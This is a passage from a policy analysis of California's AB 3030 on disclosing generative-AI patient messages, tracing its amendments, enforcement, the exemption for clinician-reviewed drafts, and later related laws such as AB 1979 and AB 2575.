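The staff's idea that a warned patient will read more critically is more promising for errors of fact, because patients know facts that the model lacks and that a busy doctor may forget. They know which pills they take, whether they have had a vaccine and how they hurt their elbow. Sugimoto's patient would have spotted the claim about drug use immediately. A patient may assume that a doctor had a good reason for writing a strange instruction, but has less cause to defer to it after learning that software wrote it. AB 3030 also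 requires instructions for reaching a person whom the patient can ask.

The Tylenol example fits this argument well, but the error may be unusually easy to spot. Thirty extra-strength tablets contain 15 grams of the drug, nearly four times the usual daily maximum for an adult. Many patients would question that dose whoever wrote the message. They would have more trouble spotting the error in a message telling someone with liver disease that the ordinary maximum dose is fine, because it looks like normal advice. Omissions are even harder to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong when a draft fails to ask a follow-up question, the fault that Dartmouth's researchers often found.

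The simulation is also discouraging because its doctors were there to review AI drafts and still missed most of the errors. Patients have a stronger motive to read carefully, but most know far less medicine, and knowing that AI wrote something doesn't tell them which sentence to doubt.

General doubt can also do harm, since most of the messages patients doubt may be right. If the disclaimer led patients to ignore a random tenth of the same 1,000 messages, 30 of which contain serious errors, they would on average ignore 3 bad messages and 97 good ones. The experiments on labels suggest that this is a real danger, because people became less willing to follow advice that a physician had checked.

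If those patients called the clinic instead, the calls about the 97 good messages would take some time, but the 3 bad ones might get corrected. That would be a much better result, and it depends more on the instructions for reaching a human than on the disclaimer. It also depends on who answers the phone. Patients would have been able to reach a human health care provider under Calderon's April version of the bill, but the final law allows the contact to be an employee with no medical training, who may be no better than the patient at recognising a bad answer.

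## Disclosure as a limited form of regulation

AB 3030 does not restrict what a clinic's software may write to patients. This is light-touch regulation, which requires little and does not limit how the technology is used. Calderon did not use that phrase in her written statement or in either committee presentation. She called AB 3030 a "good governance" bill but never said what good governance required beyond the disclaimer. According to CalMatters, she said in April that the bill would "advance" the ethical use of generative AI, and by June she said it would "ensure" it.

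Calderon's only recorded argument for a light rule is about penalties. The March version of the bill had none, and staff of the Assembly Committee on Health asked how anyone would enforce it. They paraphrased her as answering that the bill lacked "teeth" in order to "send a market signal" about what the state expected of private entities, while keeping a cautious balance between under-regulation and overregulation.

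A signal might be enough for a large hospital with a compliance department. UC San Diego was already disclosing its AI drafts without a law requiring it. But the experiments on labels suggest that an honest disclaimer slightly lowers patients' satisfaction and trust. Without penalties, clinics would have a market incentive not to disclose, because a clinic that keeps quiet avoids that loss, at least until somebody finds out.

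The committee's staff gave a better defence of starting small. Under the heading "Risk of Paralysis by Analysis", they wrote that doing nothing about a powerful technology was also risky, and that first attempts at regulation would be imperfect. They also cited a briefing paper for a February 2024 hearing that treated disclosure as a stopgap. If disclosure is a stopgap, AB 3030 should be judged partly by what the Legislature did next.

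### How the bill changed

The March version not only left out penalties but also protected anyone who failed to disclose from professional discipline and from civil and criminal liability for that failure. The health committee's staff thought this protection unnecessary because the bill created no specific penalty. They also called it a bad precedent and warned that it could confuse the question of liability for other things. For example, if a patient sued over harm from an unlabelled AI message that told them to double a dose, the clinic might argue that the protection covered the advice as well as the failure to disclose.

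Calderon accepted the committee's amendments on 9 April. The bill's 11 April version no longer had the general immunity, but it still ruled out discipline against a provider's licence. It also prevented section 1290 of the Health and Safety Code from applying. That section makes wilful or repeated violations of the rules for health facilities a misdemeanor.

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected to the remaining exemptions. They saw no reason to exempt AI communications in particular, which they thought called for more caution than messages from humans. They wrote that the exemptions would probably encourage clinics to adopt generative AI "at the cost of patient safety" and would undermine the bill's aim of telling patients about it. Calderon agreed to drop them. She did not repeat the market-signal argument in June, and by then it no longer applied to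 the bill.

The same committee rewrote the rest of the text. Earlier versions covered online and telephone responses and let a clinic add that a human had reviewed a message. The rewritten bill covered all written and spoken communications and required the label on a reviewed written message to mention both the AI and the human.

The Senate amendments narrowed the bill again. The bill-tracking site Plural lists the 18 June changes as the author's own, while the 27 June changes followed the Senate Health Committee's hearing.

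| Version (2024) | Messages covered | Written messages that a professional has reviewed | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Online and telephone responses | Disclaimer; clinic may add that a human reviewed it | Shield against discipline and civil and criminal liability |
| 11 April | Same | Same | Shield against licence discipline and section 1290 |
| 25 April | All written and spoken communications | Disclaimer must mention AI and human review | No shield |
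| 18 June | Only those with patient clinical information | Same | No shield |
| 27 June | Same | No disclaimer | Licensing authorities named as enforcers |

The exemption for reviewed messages was easy to miss. In an August analysis, the Medical Board of California, which would enforce the law against doctors, listed the exemption among the recent amendments, but two pages later it still said that a reviewed message needed a label.

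### Who can punish a violation

The final law relies on the state's existing licensing system for enforcement. The State Department of Public Health enforces it against the hospitals and clinics it licenses, and the Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart enforces it against physicians. The section doesn't give patients a right to sue over a missing disclaimer.

AB 3030 doesn't set a fine either, as the law firm Duane Morris' *California Passes Novel Law Governing Generative AI in Healthcare* (2024) points out. Wrigley's *California AB 3030*, a summary for the Future of Privacy Forum, says the existing powers may include civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and the suspension or loss of a permit. A clinic that forgot one disclaimer would presumably face much less. Wrigley also quotes a committee's remark that providers are exempt from licensing consequences, but the remark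 describes an exemption that the Assembly removed in April 2024.

Breaking the disclosure rule in AB 3030 probably doesn't carry criminal penalties. The California Legislature's 27 June version of the bill moved the rule into a new chapter of the code. The bill had previously imposed costs on local government by creating a crime, but the 27 June version changed the entry for such costs from "yes" to "no".

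So the law has more teeth than Calderon first proposed, though they are borrowed.

### What hospitals, doctors and telehealth companies wanted

The California Hospital Association had no position on the bill in April. Its representative, Vanessa Gonzalez, told the Assembly Health Committee only that it had concerns about losing the protection from civil and criminal liability. By June the association opposed the bill. At the Senate hearing on 26 June, its vice president Mark Farouk said the amendments Calderon had just accepted would end that opposition, according to CalMatters. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, said it was neutral.

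Neither speaker spelled out the earlier objections. Calderon said the new language would "strike a balance and address opposition's concerns". In *AB 3030 (Calderon)*, a letter of 12 August, Farouk and Soares (2024) confirmed that the two associations were neutral, crediting productive discussions with the bill's author and "the most recent amendment", which contained the review exemption. The hospitals never got their original shield back, but the exemption was probably worth more to them because it took ordinary AI-drafted replies out of the law altogether.

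The California Radiological Society had asked for much the same thing in April. It questioned the need for a disclosure on work that a health care provider had approved. Its examples were software that moves a scan with a possible brain haemorrhage to the front of the queue, preliminary reports that a radiologist finalises, clinical notes partly written by AI, and emails that AI starts and a physician completes. The first was not a good objection, because sorting scans isn't communicating with a patient. The others were fair, since patients often read reports and notes through the portal, and the exemption covered them.

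ATA Action (2024), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, wrote to Calderon on 29 July to support the bill "with the addition of the recent amendments". It thought the transparency and accountability standards were appropriate, but found the term "patient clinical information" too broad and expected regulators to clarify it. The section doesn't require any agency to do so.

### The exemption for reviewed messages

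Calderon accepted the exemption in a speech on 26 June, then cited UC San Diego's pilot, whose doctor-reviewed replies would no longer need a disclaimer.

There is still a decent case for the exemption. A doctor who sends a draft under their own name takes responsibility for it, as they would for a letter drafted by an assistant. Patients also get fewer notices, so they are less likely to tire of them. And the exemption avoids the awkward question of how much of a message AI must write before the label applies. If a doctor deletes nine of a draft's ten sentences, for example, "generated by AI" would be a strange description of the result.

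The best argument for the final law's exemption for reviewed messages is that it gives clinics a reason to have someone read the AI's draft. Under the text of 25 April, a clinic had to mention AI whether or not a professional had checked the message. The German experiments suggest that a clinic that paid for review might have got no credit for it from patients.

Unfortunately, a quick glance may earn the same exemption as a careful reading. Two years later, legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026) that checking an AI's output is a different mental task from writing medical advice. They cited a 2023 experiment in which clinicians diagnosed lung and heart conditions from X-rays. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 76–78% with a good AI model but fell to 62% with a systematically biased one, even when they were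 given explanations of how the AI had reached its answer.

Diagnosing from an X-ray is a different task from answering a portal message, but the staff also described a study of AI-drafted replies to cancer patients' messages. It suggested that physicians might adopt the model's assessment of the patient instead of just using its wording to convey their own. If that happens often, doctors are legally responsible for judgments that came partly from the software, and patients have no indication of this.

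The exemption fits Calderon's concern for accuracy better than her claim that patients should know who they are communicating with. Even the hospital and medical associations wrote that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers or were generated by AI". A reviewed draft may be both, and the label of 25 April would have told patients so.

The Legislature could also have kept the exemption and asked for evidence that doctors had read the drafts. San Diego's pilot shows that a health system can time its doctors' reading. A time log can't prove that a doctor thought about a draft, but it would show if someone approved forty in a minute.

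### Why only generative AI

The health committee's staff also asked why generative AI should require disclosure when other automation does not. Should a patient be told, for example, when a program fills in a reply according to fixed rules and a clinician checks it?

The privacy committee's analysis suggests that hallucination is mainly a problem of generative AI. Someone can check a template before any patient sees it, whereas a language model may write a new sentence, and make a new mistake, each time. This is a good reason to treat templates and generative AI differently, but it doesn't make templates safe. A rule-based program with a wrong threshold could send the same bad advice to thousands of patients, and AB 3030 wouldn't require a disclaimer on any of it.

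The boundary also leaves a way around the law. A clinic could use a predictive model to read a patient's message and pick a stock answer that a nurse wrote earlier. No human would have looked at the patient's question, but the disclaimer probably wouldn't be required because the software hadn't generated any new text. The patient might reasonably want to know about that as well. The staff suggested that a broader consumer protection rule might handle disclosure better than one written only for health care.

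### Stronger laws since 2024

The American Medical Association set a stricter standard in November 2023, before Calderon introduced her bill. Its principles, which the health committee's staff summarised for the April hearing, prohibit AI tools from creating communications on a physician's behalf without the physician's consent and "final review". Under that rule a clinic couldn't send an unchecked message in a doctor's name, even if the message disclosed the use of AI. The staff found the bill consistent with the association's separate principle on disclosure.

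California has since moved some way towards restricting the use of AI itself. AB 489, by Assembly member Mia Bonta, became law in 2025 and prohibits AI systems from misrepresenting themselves as titled health care professionals. It lets state boards take legal action against the companies that deploy these systems and also against their developers, whom AB 3030 leaves out.

AB 489 and AB 3030 cover different kinds of deception. The staff's 2026 analysis describes voice agents from the company Hippocratic AI, including "Andrew", which talks patients through starting dialysis. A first name is not a professional title, so Andrew wouldn't obviously break AB 489. But if a California clinic used it to discuss a patient's health, AB 3030 would require a spoken disclaimer.

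SB 503, Senator Akilah Weber Pierson's bill on bias, stalled in September 2025 and passed the Assembly in August 2026 by 70 votes to 1. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 503* (2026). Staff said in April 2026 that it would require developers and users of patient care decision tools to take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of discrimination. It addresses a problem that patients can't detect from their own messages, but it may not change much for hospitals. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* says of the 2025 version that federal law already required providers to identify and mitigate such risks.

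Newsom signed AB 1979, also by Bonta, the same day. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill and rejected what it called the "false promise" of having AI do the clinical work while a human signs off. The bill's March 2026 version would have banned AI from any activity requiring a licensed professional's judgment, including educating patients about their health problems. The California Medical Association objected that this would rule out AI tools even when a physician directly supervised them, and the hospitals opposed the bill unless lawmakers removed its prohibitions.

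The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), is narrower. Clinics may not use AI to "independently perform" a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed people. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals can exercise their own judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Clinics may still automate communication that needs no professional judgment, such as telling patients that their records have been updated.

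This could narrow the range of messages for which Calderon's disclaimer is enough. AB 3030 allows the unreviewed message in the earlier example, which advises a repeat potassium test, if it carries a label. But if deciding on the repeat test is a job for a licensed professional, AB 1979 forbids the clinic to leave that decision to the software, even with a label. Both laws would allow a message that only reports the result. AB 1979 should take effect in January 2027, and boards and courts will have to decide the cases that fall between these two.

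AB 1979 also extends California's medical privacy law to businesses that offer health care chatbots directly to consumers. This addresses the concern about patients' information in Calderon's fact sheet more directly than the disclaimer does.

AB 2575, by Assembly member Liz Ortega, was the bill that dealt most with the quality of human review. It would have stopped employers from punishing health workers solely for overriding, or relying on, an AI system that supports clinical decisions. The passed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would also have prevented a company that developed or deployed such a system from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it ended the company's own liability. Existing law already stops defendants from blaming harm on an AI acting autonomously. An earlier version of the bill would have required clinics to give workers information about the tools they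 used, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. The Assembly approved the final bill by 51 votes to 16, and Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

AB 3030's exemption assumes that a reviewer is free to reject a draft. AB 1979 requires clinics to take reasonable steps to protect that freedom where AI supports clinical decisions. But as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) notes, AB 2575's protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law. A nurse whose manager complains that she rewrites too many drafts therefore has less to rely on than she might have had.

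### Whether clinics comply

It is unclear how well clinics have followed AB 3030 since January 2025, or whether any regulator has punished a violation. The 2026 staff analysis lists the law among existing laws but reports no results. It notes that many health systems now use AI to suggest replies for clinicians to review, which the law allows without a disclaimer.

The Medical Board expected its enforcement costs to be "likely minor" and to come from complaints. But a patient usually can't tell that an unmarked message should have carried a disclaimer, so few will complain. If a clinic kept records of who opened each message before it was sent, an inspector could compare them with the messages its software produced.
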